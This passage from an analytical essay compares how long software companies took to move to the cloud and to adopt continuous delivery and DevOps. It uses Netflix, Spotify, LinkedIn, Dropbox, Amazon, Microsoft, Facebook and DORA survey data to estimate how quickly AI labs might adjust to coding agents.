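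4. Size. The fast case relies on labs being small, and they have been hiring quickly. Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later, suggests that rapid hiring has a cost of its own. Bresnahan and Greenstein found no clear effect of size, but they measured it by computers, mostly at large organizations.
5. The effect on research. If labs have adjusted, their models should be improving faster than before, unless something other than the organization of work is holding them back.

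## How long software companies took to move to the cloud

Amazon began renting out storage and computing power over the internet in 2006. Netflix finished moving to Amazon's cloud in January 2016, Spotify closed the last of its own data centers in 2018, and LinkedIn still runs its own in 2026. All three companies employ many good programmers, so the dates seem to support the view that software companies adjust slowly, though AI tools may not follow the same course.

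How slow they look depends on when the count starts and stops. It helps to keep three clocks apart:

- The launch clock starts in 2006, when commercial cloud services went on sale. It includes years in which the services were still poor.
- The decision clock starts when a company commits to moving and stops when it finishes.
- The benefit clock also starts with the decision, but stops when the company has most of the benefit, which can be well before or after the move is complete.

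### What a move involves

Suppose the payroll company with 200 programmers decides to move from its own machines to the cloud. It first lists its systems and works out which depend on which, because the program that prints payslips will fail if someone moves the salary database without it. It then decides whether to copy or rebuild each system.

Engineers can copy a system to the cloud ("lift and shift") by renting machines like the old ones and installing the same software on them. This is quick and staff have little to learn, but the company keeps its old inefficiencies. If payroll needs 50 machines for two days at the end of the month and 10 on the other 28 days, a copied system that has to keep all 50 running uses 1,500 machine-days a month. A rebuilt system that rents the extra 40 only for those two days uses 380. But rebuilding takes much longer, and programmers have to learn a new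 way to write software.

Data is harder to move than programs because customers keep changing it. Engineers copy everything as it stands one day, send over the changes made since, check that the two versions match, and then switch to the new one. Volume can also be a problem. A petabyte (a million gigabytes) takes about nine days to send over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second. Spotify had more than 100 petabytes, according to its chief architect, Gustavsson (2019), in *Views From The Cloud*. Sending that much over such a line would have taken two and a half years.

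During the move, the company runs two systems at once, as some of the mainframe sites did. If the project stalls halfway, the company may keep paying for both for years.

The company also has to retrain people and find a new way to control costs. Staff who used to order and install servers have to learn to write software that rents them. When a company buys its own machines, a manager approves the spending first, but in the cloud an engineer can rent a hundred machines in minutes. At a dollar an hour each, leaving them on by mistake for a month costs $72,000. Someone has to watch the bills and decide which team is responsible for which charge, which takes more than programming skill.

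### Rebuilding at Netflix and copying at Spotify

Netflix says its move to the cloud began in August 2008, when a corrupted database kept it from shipping DVDs for three days. It says it wanted to stop relying on single large systems whose failure could bring down the service. It chose Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for its size and range of services. Netflix also doubts it could have installed servers fast enough in its own data centers to keep up with viewing, which rose about a thousandfold in eight years.

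Netflix rebuilt nearly everything when it moved to Amazon's cloud, because it expected that copying its systems unchanged would bring the old problems along. It split one large program into hundreds of small services and replaced its relational databases with other kinds. Its engineering teams also began making their own decisions with self-service tools, instead of going through budget approvals, centrally coordinated releases and waits of several weeks for hardware.

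By 2015, Netflix had moved all the services that customers used to the cloud. It left billing and the records of customers and employees until last because it wanted a secure way to move them. According to Computer Weekly's *Netflix is now 100% all-in on the AWS cloud*, the Wall Street Journal suggested in August 2015 that the move would be finished by the end of the summer. It took until January 2016, and Netflix still delivered its video through its own network after that.

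In those seven years, Netflix replaced its software and reorganized its engineering as well as learning to use a cloud. Its account doesn't break down how much of the time each took.

Spotify experimented with virtual machines in 2010, cloud software called CloudStack in 2012 and Amazon's service in 2013, according to *Spotify's journey to GCP*, a set of slides by Lapitsky, an engineer who helped manage the eventual move to Google's cloud. Spotify chose Google in 2015 and announced the move in February 2016. A vice president explained that cloud services had not previously been good or cheap enough to be a significantly better option (SiliconANGLE, 2016).

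At Spotify, about 100 teams had to move some 2,000 services and 20,000 daily data jobs to the cloud. Half a dozen Spotify engineers ran the project with a team from Google. They built a color-coded display of what had moved, wrote teaching material for common cases, and set up two-week sprints in which a team did nothing but move its systems. The services that play music went first, and the teams copied them unchanged. Teams that processed data could rewrite their code if they had time.

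Google also had to add features for a customer of Spotify's size, including better private networking and controls over who could do what. By May 2017 all of Spotify's traffic went to Google's cloud. Spotify closed the first of its four data centers that December and the other three in 2018.

If each team needed only one sprint, it spent two weeks on a move that took the company over two years, from first planning to moving the last of the traffic. Most of that time would then have gone into choosing a provider, closing gaps in Google's product, preparing for the move and scheduling the teams.

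Spotify took less than half as long as Netflix, but the difference may not be due only to copying rather than rebuilding. Spotify started seven years later, when better cloud services were available. Lapitsky's slides also show that Spotify had already divided its software into about a thousand small services and automated its data centers, while Netflix had to break up its large program during the move.

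Copying software to the cloud unchanged can also postpone work. Spotify moved most of its streaming software this way, but had to redesign the system that records what listeners do for Google's cloud (Spotify, 2019). By the time it published *Changing the Wheels on a Moving Bus* (2021), Spotify was migrating that system again. It had finished leaving its data centers in 2018 but was still adjusting to the cloud after that.

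### Why LinkedIn stopped and Dropbox left

LinkedIn announced in July 2019 that it would move to Azure, the cloud run by Microsoft, which had owned LinkedIn since 2016. It had considered the cloud many times and had always decided to wait. In VentureBeat's *LinkedIn is migrating to Microsoft Azure*, LinkedIn's head of engineering, Mohak Shroff, said the move would take at least three years and cost about as much as it saved. He hoped it would free engineers from building things that Azure already offered, such as tools for processing video.

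Three years later, LinkedIn put the move on hold. CNBC's *LinkedIn shelved planned move to Microsoft Azure* (2023) quotes a June 2022 staff memo that attributed the pause to heavy demand for Azure and said the resources would go to outside customers. One of CNBC's sources instead blamed problems LinkedIn had when it tried to use its own software tools in place of Azure's. LinkedIn kept about 100 internal applications on Azure and started building another data center.

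The memo describes a sensible business decision. Suppose LinkedIn would occupy Azure machines that outside customers would rent for $150 million a year, and that it can do the same work in its own data centers for $100 million a year. As long as Azure has customers waiting, moving LinkedIn costs Microsoft $50 million a year, even if the migration is free. The trouble with the tools looks more like a failed adjustment. Both reasons may be true, but a company has an obvious motive to cite customer demand in a memo rather than trouble with the tools.

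In 2026, LinkedIn presented its data centers as an advantage. It planned to go a year without adding computing or storage capacity, after roughly doubling the work it got from its existing AI chips in six months. Its head of infrastructure credited the company's control over every layer of its systems. TechRadar's *LinkedIn says it won't be spending big on AI hardware this year* calls this reading of the 2022 retreat self-serving, "but it is not obviously wrong".

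GitHub, which Microsoft also owns, made the opposite choice in October 2025 because it was running out of room at its Virginia data centers and needed more capacity for its AI products. Neowin's *Microsoft will reduce GitHub's independence and move its servers to Azure* reports that GitHub decided to delay new features to concentrate on the move, and aimed to leave its own data centers within 24 months. Two years earlier, CNBC had listed GitHub among the businesses Microsoft had already moved to Azure, so a company can evidently count as "moved" while much of its service still runs on its own machines. In 2026, Azure reportedly couldn't keep up with GitHub's growth, and TechRadar's *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* reports that Microsoft turned to Amazon for more. That shortage makes the one in LinkedIn's memo easier to believe, though it came four years later.

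Dropbox is a clearer case of a company that had good reason not to use the cloud. Computerworld's *Why Dropbox left Amazon's cloud and built its own from scratch* reports that, from the beginning, Dropbox stored its users' files with Amazon and ran its databases and web services in its own data centers. It had no old storage system to replace, so it could use Amazon's with almost no adjustment lag. It later built its own storage system because, according to Dropbox's *Magic Pocket infrastructure*, it could make that system faster for its particular kind of storage and, at its scale, cheaper. Fortune's *Dropbox's Magic Pocket* (2016) also mentions lower equipment costs over time.

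A simple model shows why the same company might be right to rent at first and right to leave later. Renting costs r for each petabyte per month. Owning costs o for each petabyte, plus a fixed amount F for engineers and buildings. Owning is cheaper once the amount stored, S, is large enough:

S > F / (r − o)

Suppose renting storage costs $20,000 a petabyte each month, while owning it costs $10,000 a petabyte plus a fixed $2 million. The two cost the same at 200 petabytes. Dropbox had about 40 petabytes in 2012 and 500 by 2016. At these invented prices, it would have paid $0.8 million a month to rent its storage in 2012 and $2.4 million to own it. By 2016, renting would have cost $10 million a month and owning $7 million.

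Dropbox made its own storage a major project in the summer of 2013. In August 2014 it began a trial, copying data between two locations, and it kept extra backups for another six months. In February 2015 it began storing some users' files only on its own machines. By 7 October 2015 it was serving 90 percent of its data itself, about three weeks ahead of schedule. It still planned to use Amazon to store data in Germany for European business customers.

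That is fast for a system Dropbox had to build from scratch. Storage probably lends itself to such speed because a program that saves and fetches files can often stay the same when the machines behind it change. Few people outside the storage team would have had to work differently.

Low or falling use of the cloud counts as an adjustment lag only if using it more would have benefited the company. The fall in Dropbox's share of work in the cloud in 2015 was not a lag, because the company had used the cloud for as long as it was the better deal. It is hard to say whether LinkedIn lagged, because the expected savings were about zero from the start.

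### The three clocks compared

Neither Netflix nor Spotify published a measurement of when it had most of the benefit of moving to the cloud. As a rough substitute, the table's benefit clock uses the date when all customer traffic or services had moved. For Dropbox, the last two columns show how long it took to leave the cloud.

| Company | Launch clock | Decision clock | Benefit clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
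| Netflix | About 10 years | Almost 7½ years | At most 6½ years |
| Spotify | About 12 years | About 3 years | About 2 years |
| LinkedIn | 20 years so far | Halted after 3 years | No date |
| Dropbox | Used the cloud from its start | Over 2 years to leave | About 2 years |

An adjustment lag starts when a tool becomes available to an organization. Counting from Amazon's 2006 launch may overstate the lag, because what Amazon sold then was much more limited than what Spotify bought from Google in 2015. If Spotify is right that earlier services weren't good enough, its years of waiting were not part of the lag. Counting from a company's decision to move can understate the lag, since a company can spend years hesitating over a tool that would already have helped it.

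Spotify's lag was two to four years, if the count starts somewhere between its trial of Amazon's service in 2013 and its decision in 2015. Netflix decided early, so its lag was six to nine years, depending on whether the count starts in 2006 or 2008 and on how much of the benefit arrived before the last customer-facing services moved. Both firms needed years even though they were skilled. But two companies that wrote up their own successes are a poor sample, and firms whose moves went badly have less reason to publish the dates.

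### Cloud use across the economy

Surveys cover many more firms, but they only show how many had bought cloud services by a given year, not when a firm decided to move or when it benefited from the move. Netflix, Spotify, LinkedIn and Dropbox would all have counted as cloud users in 2016 or soon after, although Netflix had moved everything it could, Dropbox had just left and Spotify had barely started.

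Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 17.8 percent of EU firms paid for cloud services in 2014, eight years after the launch (figures republished by EUbusiness). The share was 45.3 percent in 2023 and 52.7 percent in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus enterprises keep pace with EU shift to cloud services* (2026). So it took about nineteen years for half of EU firms to buy any cloud service.

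Most of that use is simple. In 2025, 85 percent of the firms that paid for cloud services used them for e-mail and 72 percent for office software, but only 28 percent (about 15 percent of all firms) rented computing power to run their own software. Switching to online e-mail involves almost none of the work that took Netflix seven years.

In 2018, Eurostat found that 65 percent of firms in Finland used the cloud, compared with 8 percent in Bulgaria. The Bulgarian National Statistical Institute's *ICT usage and e-commerce in enterprises* reports that Bulgaria reached 17.8 percent in 2025, which was the EU average in 2014. Firms in both countries could buy much the same services, so the difference must come mostly from the firms and their surroundings.

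The information and communication sector was well ahead of other sectors in using cloud services. In Bulgaria, 56.2 percent of its firms used paid cloud services in 2025, three times the national share. In Luxembourg, the sector seems to have reached 71 percent in 2021, compared with 33 percent for all firms and 13 percent for hotels and restaurants, according to Chronicle.lu's *33% of Luxembourg businesses used cloud computing in 2021*. The sector's lead over the national share was about 38 percentage points in both countries. EU-wide use grew by about 3.2 points a year from 2014 to 2025, so that lead equals roughly twelve years of average growth.

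That conversion is crude because it applies the EU's pace to two small countries. The sector also includes broadcasters, publishers and telephone companies, so it is only a loose guide to software-native firms. Even in this sector, 44 percent of Bulgarian firms still did not pay for any cloud service in 2025.

Larger firms were also more likely to use the cloud. In Bulgaria, 49.1 percent of firms with at least 250 people used paid cloud services, compared with 14.7 percent of those with 10 to 49. Part of this gap comes from how users are counted in the surveys, because a large firm has many departments and counts as a user if just one of them buys a cloud service.

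Eurostat's survey leaves out finance and, in most countries, firms with fewer than ten people. Its methods page, *Statistics on ICT usage and e-commerce introduced* (2024), describes results by size and industry but not by firm age. The US Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey is more useful on age. In the 2018 edition, 54 percent of firms had digitized at least one business function and bought at least one cloud service, according to NCSES, a US government statistics agency. Very small, older businesses were the only group that seemed to lag in digitizing. Dinlersoz, a Census economist, and his coauthors list size and age as "key correlates" of the use of advanced technology in their slides on the survey.

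It is harder to tell whether young firms also gained more. ITIF's *Adoption of Advanced Technologies Associated With Higher Labor Productivity in 2016–2018* (2022) discusses a study by Daron Acemoglu and coauthors that used a later edition of the survey, with responses from 300,000 firms. Firms that had adopted at least one of five technologies, including the cloud, produced 11.4 percent more per worker than firms that had adopted none. That comparison adjusts for firm age, so it can't show whether young firms gained more than old ones. It also doesn't separate the cloud's effect from that of the other four technologies, and more productive firms may simply be more likely to buy new technology.

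Many adopters seem to have changed their staffing little. In the U.S. Census Bureau's *Census Bureau’s 2023 Annual Business Survey Provides Insight into Technology Adoption* (2025), the most common answer for each of the five technologies was that the number of workers had stayed the same between 2020 and 2022. A firm that used a technology only for something simple, such as e-mail, would give that answer, and so would a firm that changed people's jobs but not the number of people it employed.

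Young firms have a clear advantage because they can start in the cloud and never have to move, but not all of them did so. Spotify and Dropbox both launched in 2008. Dropbox stored its files on Amazon's machines from the start, while Spotify built up four data centers and then had to spend years moving out of them.

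## How long continuous delivery and DevOps took to spread

Continuous delivery and DevOps change how programmers get their work to users. They are separate from the move to the cloud, since a company can move all its software there and still release a new version only four times a year. Vendors sell tools that help, but a company can't buy the practices themselves, so it spends most of the adjustment lag reorganizing.

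### One code change, before and after

Suppose a programmer at the payroll company finds that payslips round overtime wrongly, and the correction takes ten lines of code.

Under the old arrangement, she makes the correction in an afternoon on a branch, a separate copy of the code. Six weeks later all the programmers merge their branches and spend several days sorting out where two people changed the same lines. Testers then work through a checklist by hand for three weeks. The programmers hand the release to the operations staff, who run the machines and install it on a Saturday night. The ten-line correction has taken about ten weeks to reach customers. If payslips fail on Monday, the operations staff have to find the fault among hundreds of changes they didn't write.

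Under continuous delivery, she sends the ten lines to the shared main branch the same afternoon. Automated tests check them within minutes and a colleague reads them. A chain of programs called a pipeline then installs the new version on 2 percent of the machines and, if errors don't rise, on the rest. A bigger change, such as a new payslip layout, goes out in pieces behind a feature flag, a setting that hides unfinished work from users. Continuous Delivery's *Continuous Integration* describes flags as a new name for the old idea of configuration options and says that only teams releasing several times a day really need them. Under DevOps, she too may get a call at home if payslips fail.

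Continuous deployment extends continuous delivery by automatically releasing every change that passes the tests. Companies often use the two terms loosely.

### Why everything has to change together

Releasing software more often makes no sense until testing takes little work. If each release takes 40 hours of hand testing and installation, four releases a year take 160 hours. Ten releases every working day would take 100,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about fifty people.

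Automated tests also have to be reliable. A "flaky" test is one that sometimes fails when nothing is wrong. If a company has 1,000 tests and each fails by chance once in 1,000 runs, a good change passes all of them only 37 percent of the time. Programmers soon learn to ignore the failures, including the real ones. In *CI/CD at scale*, LinkedIn engineer Faber (2017) called a flaky test worse than no test. LinkedIn looked for flaky tests by running its tests repeatedly overnight on unchanged code.

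Faults are easier to find when each release contains fewer changes. If each change has a 1 percent chance of containing a serious fault, a release of 100 changes has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one, and engineers may have to search all 100 changes to find it. Releasing the changes one at a time lets through just as many faults, but engineers can tell which change caused each one.

The design of the software limits how often programmers can release it. If 200 programmers work on one program whose tests take six hours, and each test run must finish before the next starts, they can release at most four times a day, and one person's mistake holds up everyone else. Splitting the program into services that teams can test and release separately removes that limit, but it can take years.

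Companies also have to change what they hold each team responsible for. If a company rewards programmers for new features and blames operations staff for outages, the operations staff have good reason to refuse releases. Allspaw and Hammond (2009), two engineers at the photo-sharing site Flickr, built their talk *10 deploys per day* around this conflict. They observed that a business needs change but that change causes most outages. A company can therefore discourage change or make it less risky, and Flickr chose the latter.

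### When the ideas became available

Programmers had been merging and testing their work daily since the 1990s, a practice called "continuous integration". The Flickr talk at the Velocity conference in late June 2009 (Hammond, 2009, *Dev and Ops Cooperation at Velocity 2009*) helped to start the DevOps movement. According to Data Center Knowledge (2009), the speakers said Flickr deployed its entire site ten times on a normal day, and the talk generated the most buzz of any at the conference.

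Much of the talk was practical advice. Flickr's engineers could build and release the site in one step, and a log recorded who had released what and when. They kept unfinished features behind flags, which they could also use to turn features off in an emergency. Before a release, Allspaw and Hammond wanted programmers to tell operations staff which measurements would change, what might go wrong, how anyone would notice and what to do about it. The two speakers gave as much attention to respect, trust and avoiding blame as to the tools.

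Jez Humble and David Farley's book *Continuous Delivery* followed in 2010 and explained in detail how to build a pipeline. If the lag starts when the method became publicly available, 2009 or 2010 is a fair starting date for most firms, though a few had already worked this way for years.

### Amazon, LinkedIn and Microsoft

Amazon began changing how it built and ran software before the term DevOps existed. Its technology chief, Werner Vogels, told ACM Queue in 2006 that by 2001 the large program behind Amazon's shop could no longer grow with the business. Amazon divided it into services, each with its own data, and gave each service to a small team that also ran it. Vogels summarized the rule as "you build it, you run it". In 2011 an Amazon engineer reported that on weekdays the company released software every 11.6 seconds on average. That is about 7,400 releases a day, which would be about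 seven per team if they were spread over a thousand teams.

Amazon's new arrangement was working by 2006, so it took at most about five years to set up. Amazon had no book or conference talk to copy, so one might have expected later adopters to be faster.

LinkedIn still needed years to make the change, even with the book and Flickr's example. By 2011 its engineering team had outgrown its way of working. Lau's *Build and Deploy Code in Small Chunks to Reduce Risk* describes how programmers developed features on separate branches for days or weeks, then merged them in large batches. Six months after LinkedIn went public, its head of engineering, Kevin Scott, stopped all work on new features until the company had rebuilt its systems, according to First Round Review's *How I Structured Engineering Teams at LinkedIn and AdMob for Success*. Lau says the halt lasted two months.

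It is harder to say when LinkedIn finished. Bloomberg reported in 2013 that the company was upgrading its site three times a day. Toy's conference abstract, *The Evolution of Continuous Delivery at Scale @ Linkedin*, describes the move from a release every two weeks to releases at any time for any part of the system. But Faber's slides date the adoption of continuous delivery on the main site to 2015. That year LinkedIn set a goal of three releases a day, with no more than three hours between a programmer submitting a change and users getting it. It met the goal for its mobile website and apps in 2015 and for the desktop site in 2016.

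These dates probably describe different achievements. A company can release parts of its site several times a day while other changes wait weeks, but the three-hour limit doesn't allow any change to wait that long. Faber explains that the limit left no time for slow or manual tests, so LinkedIn had to learn to write better ones. By the strictest standard, the conversion took until 2016, almost five years after the halt. Some of it was still incomplete in late 2017, when LinkedIn had released the program that supplies data to its apps 123 times in a quarter, against a target of 162.

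The third company, Microsoft, started with much less frequent releases. Its Developer Division makes Visual Studio, a program for writing software, and used to sell it in boxes. Microsoft describes a move from a three-year release cycle to a three-week one. In a 2015 talk, Microsoft's Brian Harry said that his teams had started at nine months and worked down to three weeks (Visual Studio Magazine, 2015).

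Accounts of how long this took range from two years to ten:

- AgileConnection's *Our Journey to Agile in the Microsoft Developer Division* calls it a two-year journey.
- Sam Guckenheimer, a manager in the division, wrote that it spent seven years on agile methods, which favor short rounds of work, and only then made DevOps the goal (eWeek).
- IT Revolution's *The 10 Year Microsoft Journey* (2014) describes a ten-year transformation from a four-year cycle.

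The ten-year version has three waves. Microsoft first reduced its technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make software harder to change. It then worked on getting useful features to customers faster, and only in the third wave shortened the cycle to learn from users continuously. This may explain the disagreement, because someone could reasonably say two years if they counted only the change of rhythm, or ten if they included reducing the debt. Guckenheimer says the debt fell by a factor of fifteen, so reducing it was a large part of the work.

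One Microsoft speaker called the change "incredibly painful" and said that managers, developers and testers had left because the new way of working was so different (Visual Studio Magazine (2018)). The division also made mistakes that took time to discover. It let teams choose their own schedules for sprints, the short periods into which they divide their work. Jay Schmelzer, who led the Visual Studio team, called the result "complete chaos" because teams that depended on one another finished at different times. Microsoft then put everyone on the same three-week schedule. It also changed its planning, which now covers periods of three weeks, three sprints, six months and a year, and it leaves the shorter ones mostly to engineers.

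In Visual Studio Magazine's *Microsoft's VS Team Lead Jay Schmelzer* (2018), Schmelzer gave one of the few figures for results. The number of features Visual Studio shipped in a year rose from 22 to more than 400. Microsoft surely delivered improvements sooner, but the count doesn't show how much more it delivered, because a feature built in a three-week sprint may be much smaller than one built during a three-year cycle.

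Part of Microsoft's delay also came from its customers rather than its programmers. Customers who ran its team software on their own machines got new versions every quarter, even after the online service had moved to releases every three weeks. Many of these customers have to test a new version themselves before they install it.

### Facebook, which started out releasing daily

Facebook had much less existing process to undo. Chuck Rossi, who joined in 2008 as its first release engineer, said in an interview on the company's engineering blog that its daily release grew out of the "very lightweight process" that Mark Zuckerberg and the first engineers set up (Facebook (2012)).

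For years Facebook updated its website two or three times a day. Engineers chose 500 to 700 tested changes a day for these updates, and the rest went into a larger weekly release. This system kept working as Facebook grew from a handful of engineers in 2007 to thousands. But by 2016 engineers were submitting more than 1,000 changes a day, a weekly release could contain 10,000, and the people coordinating the weekly release could not keep up.

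Facebook says it decided in April 2016 to release straight from the main branch every few hours. It tried the new system on half its employees and then on 0.1, 1 and 10 percent of web traffic. It moved all its web servers to the system over three days in April 2017. Each release then went first to employees, next to 2 percent of servers and finally to all of them, and engineers could stop it at any stage.

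So even a company that had always released quickly took a year to go from several releases a day to nearly continuous ones. During that year it improved its tools for releasing, reviewing and testing code and its systems for managing capacity and routing traffic. Rossi told Vanian (2017) that much smaller startups typically use the same techniques. A startup could presumably have set them up much faster, because it would not have had to check each step against traffic from billions of people.

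Facebook released its mobile apps on a separate schedule from its website, moving from every four weeks to every two and then every week. Facebook says mobile releases were slower because it depends on other companies' tools for phones but controls every part of its website. In the same account, it reports that output per mobile engineer stayed constant while the teams grew fifteenfold.

### What the surveys can show

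Five companies are too few to show how fast the practices spread. The largest source of data is the State of DevOps survey, which Puppet, a maker of software for managing servers, and the publisher IT Revolution started together. About 4,000 people answered in 2013, more than 9,000 in 2014, about 5,000 in 2015, 4,600 in 2016 and 3,200 in 2017. Its researchers, a group called DORA, then split from Puppet and joined Google, and each side kept running its own survey.

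DORA sorts teams mainly by four measures: how often they release, how long a change takes to reach users, how often a release causes a failure, and how quickly they recover from one. Each year, it used a statistical method to group teams that had given similar answers and then named the groups, rather than setting fixed thresholds in advance.

| Edition | Respondents | Top group | Share in top group |
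| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 1,900 | Elite | 7% |
| 2019 | About 1,000 | Elite | 20% |
| 2021 | About 1,200 | Elite | 26% |
| 2022 | About 1,350 | High (no elite group) | 11% |
| 2023 | About 3,000 | Elite | 18% |
| 2024 | About 3,000 | Elite | 19% |
| 2025 | Nearly 5,000 | Seven team profiles | No comparable figure |

DORA's list of publications confirms that there was no edition in 2020. *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* (DeBellis, Storer and colleagues, 2025) gives the sample for 2025, and *DORA Report 2025* (Schiele, 2025) describes the seven profiles. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) presents that year's report as one of three on how AI is changing software development.

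*DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that the series has stopped, at least for now, and that DORA will run no survey and publish no annual report this year. In December 2025, DORA (2025) was still inviting people to wait for the 2026 survey. Circei runs a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, so he has a commercial interest in the survey's absence.

The table doesn't show a reliable trend, because the groups changed from year to year. The share of top teams nearly quadruples in three years and then falls from 26 to 11 percent in one, and neither change is believable. Chance alone can't explain the fall, because with samples of this size it moves a share by only two or three points. The definition of the top group loosened between 2019, when an elite team got a change to users in less than a day, and 2022, when a team in the top group could take up to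 a week. In 2018 the elite teams were also part of a larger "high" group that held 48 percent of respondents, so the top share that year was either 7 or 48 percent, depending on which group is counted.

Respondents also choose whether to take part, which is just as big a problem. Suppose a quarter of all software teams release daily, and people on those teams are three times as likely as others to answer a survey about DevOps. Half of the respondents will then work on teams that release daily. If the survey later reaches a wider public and people on those teams are only twice as likely to answer, their share falls to 40 percent, even though no team has changed how often it releases.

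Perforce's *The State of DevOps Report 2026* (2026) partly avoids this by recruiting 820 people from an online panel, with quotas for region and role. But it surveyed decision-makers and people who influence purchases, and 54 percent of respondents held top executive posts. A chief technology officer may know that the company bought a pipeline without knowing that most teams still test by hand.

Help Net Security's *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (2026) reports from a JetBrains survey that 83.4 percent of respondents who use DevOps practices run automated pipelines. This figure doesn't show how widely continuous delivery has spread, because it excludes everyone who doesn't use DevOps practices and because a team can have a pipeline and still release once a quarter.

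### The dip in the middle

DORA's 2018 report described how adopting DevOps can make a team's performance worse before making it better. A team begins with a few easy successes, such as automating its installations. It can then release more often, but this creates more testing, much of which is still done by hand. Old shortcuts in the code also get in the way. Managers respond to the resulting failures by requiring extra approvals, which slow everyone down. The team gets past this stage only by working steadily on tests, design and procedures. The pattern resembles the productivity J-curve, though part of this dip is a real fall in performance.

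The evidence for a dip was that middling teams did more manual work than the weakest teams in deploying software and approving changes. This is suggestive, but DORA compared different teams in the same year and didn't follow any team through a conversion. Weak teams may get worse before they improve, or the middling teams may have had more complicated software from the beginning. The report also didn't give the length of the dip, which a manager deciding whether to persist would most want to know.

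DORA's May 2026 report on the returns to AI describes a fall in productivity over the first one to three months of using AI tools, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026). @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由* (2026) lists three causes: learning the tool, checking its output, and expanding testing and approval to handle more code. Google's calculator for estimating these returns lets companies change the assumptions, so the one to three months may be a planning figure rather than a measurement.

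### Stuck in the middle, or passing through it

After the split, Puppet's surveys measured how far each organization had developed its practices. Close to four in five were at the middle level from 2018 to 2021. In 2021, the share was 78 percent, with another 18 percent at the highest level. Puppet concluded that most organizations stall midway, and blamed cultures that discourage risk and leave responsibilities unclear. Perforce, which bought Puppet in 2022, similarly said in its 2026 announcement that DevOps had failed only where it was incomplete.

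The middle group could stay the same size even if no firm were stuck, as long as as many beginners entered it each year as firms moved up from it. Puppet would have had to survey the same firms repeatedly to find out whether this was happening. Perforce also has a commercial interest in the finding, because it sells tools that a firm with incomplete DevOps might buy. Still, if programmers control the tools and other people control the rules, one would expect a company to have a few well-automated teams but approve releases as it always did.

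### Starting with the practices and converting to them

Firms that start with continuous delivery avoid most of the work of switching to it, because they write tests along with the code. If an older company has two million lines of untested code and a programmer can write tests for 500 lines a day, testing all of it would take 4,000 days of work. That would keep twenty programmers busy for most of a year before they redesigned anything or changed any approval rules.

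| Company | Change | Time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | One large program to services that teams run themselves | At most about 5 years, from 2001 |
| LinkedIn | A release every two weeks to three a day | 2 to 5 years, from late 2011 |
| Microsoft's Developer Division | A release every three or four years to one every three weeks | 2 years for the rhythm, 7 to 10 with preparation |
| Facebook's website | Several releases a day to nearly continuous release | 1 year, from April 2016 |

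The times run from the start of a conversion until the practice was in place, so they leave out any years a company hesitated before starting. Like the dates for the cloud moves, they don't show when a company had most of the benefit, and they come only from companies that succeeded. The comparison with Facebook favors firms that start fast, because Facebook's change was a smaller step than the others.

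With those reservations, a software company that began with continuous delivery had almost no lag at first and needed about a year for a major overhaul once it had grown. A company that switched to it later needed roughly two to five years. DevOps took longer to adopt, where its adoption can be dated at all, from about five years at Amazon to between seven and ten at Microsoft, if the preparation counts. No such range exists for ordinary firms as a whole, but if Puppet's reading is right, most of them were still only partway through adopting DevOps twelve years after the Flickr talk.

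## Whether the cloud and DevOps record applies to AI tools

Netflix, Spotify, LinkedIn and Microsoft each spent two to ten years moving to the cloud or changing how they released software. Whether a frontier lab will need as long for coding agents depends on how much of that work the agents spare it, and how much work they add that servers and release pipelines did not.

### Code can stay where it is

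Netflix and Spotify spent much of their cloud migrations moving programs and data to other machines. A coding agent reads the code where it is already stored, and a programmer can ask it for a change on the first day.

Data from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, fit this. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of agents, such as configuration files or saved changes that name an agent as co-author. By April 2026, at least 26 percent of about 128,000 projects that predated September 2025 had such traces. In the team's earlier study, *Agentic Much?* (2026), adoption sped up in late February 2025, when Anthropic released its agent Claude Code, and again in mid-May, around the time several rivals appeared. Projects could hardly have responded so quickly if they had needed to rewrite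 their software first. Agent files were still less common in older projects, appearing in 11 percent of the oldest tenth of these projects and 29 percent of the youngest tenth.

On this point, the cloud record therefore overstates how long firms need to adjust to AI tools, but the DevOps record does so much less. Suppose a cloud move takes five years, four for moving systems and one for changing people's jobs. Without the migration, it would take one year. If a DevOps conversion also takes five years, but one goes into software and four into jobs and approval rules, it would still take four years without the software work.

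### Starting alone and stopping again

One engineer can try an agent without waiting for the rest of the company, just as they could rent a cloud server. So this feature alone can't make agents much faster to adopt than the cloud was.

At large firms, programmers often can't even start using a new tool on their own, because legal, security and purchasing staff must first vet the vendor and agree on terms. Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, followed 5,414 multinational firms that already kept code on GitHub's business service and could add its AI assistant, GitHub Copilot, from January 2023. A year after their regular contract review with GitHub, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for their review. GitHub and its customers had set the review schedules before Copilot existed, so the difference came from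 the timing of the reviews and not from how keen the firms were. A lab doesn't have to buy its own agent, so on this point the cloud and DevOps precedents are somewhat too pessimistic for a lab and about right for a bank.

Once a company has approved a tool, use can spread from colleague to colleague. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied tens of thousands of engineers at Microsoft, their employer, in early 2026. Engineers had over three times the odds of trying the new agent Copilot CLI if more than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager had recently used it than if none had. The researchers caution that the difference may arise because people who work together are alike.

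A trial is also easy to reverse. Microsoft had given some engineers Claude Code as well, and about four months into the rollout it announced that most of them would lose it in about a month. Spotify could not have reopened its data centers at a month's notice. Because AI tools are easy to try, companies should need less time to commit to them than the years that companies like LinkedIn spent considering the cloud. Easy trials help less after a company commits, because reversing a new division of authority is harder than canceling a software license.

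Short trials can also mislead. Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate that Microsoft's early users merged 24 percent more pull requests (proposed code changes) than they otherwise would have, with no clear fade over four months. But they also cite a study of open-source projects that used Cursor, another AI coding tool, where an early gain had disappeared by the third month, too late for a four-week trial to detect.

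### Help with its own introduction

Writing tests slows down a conversion to continuous delivery, and agents can write many of those tests. If they made that work ten times faster, the older company with two million untested lines of code would need its twenty programmers for about a month instead of most of a year.

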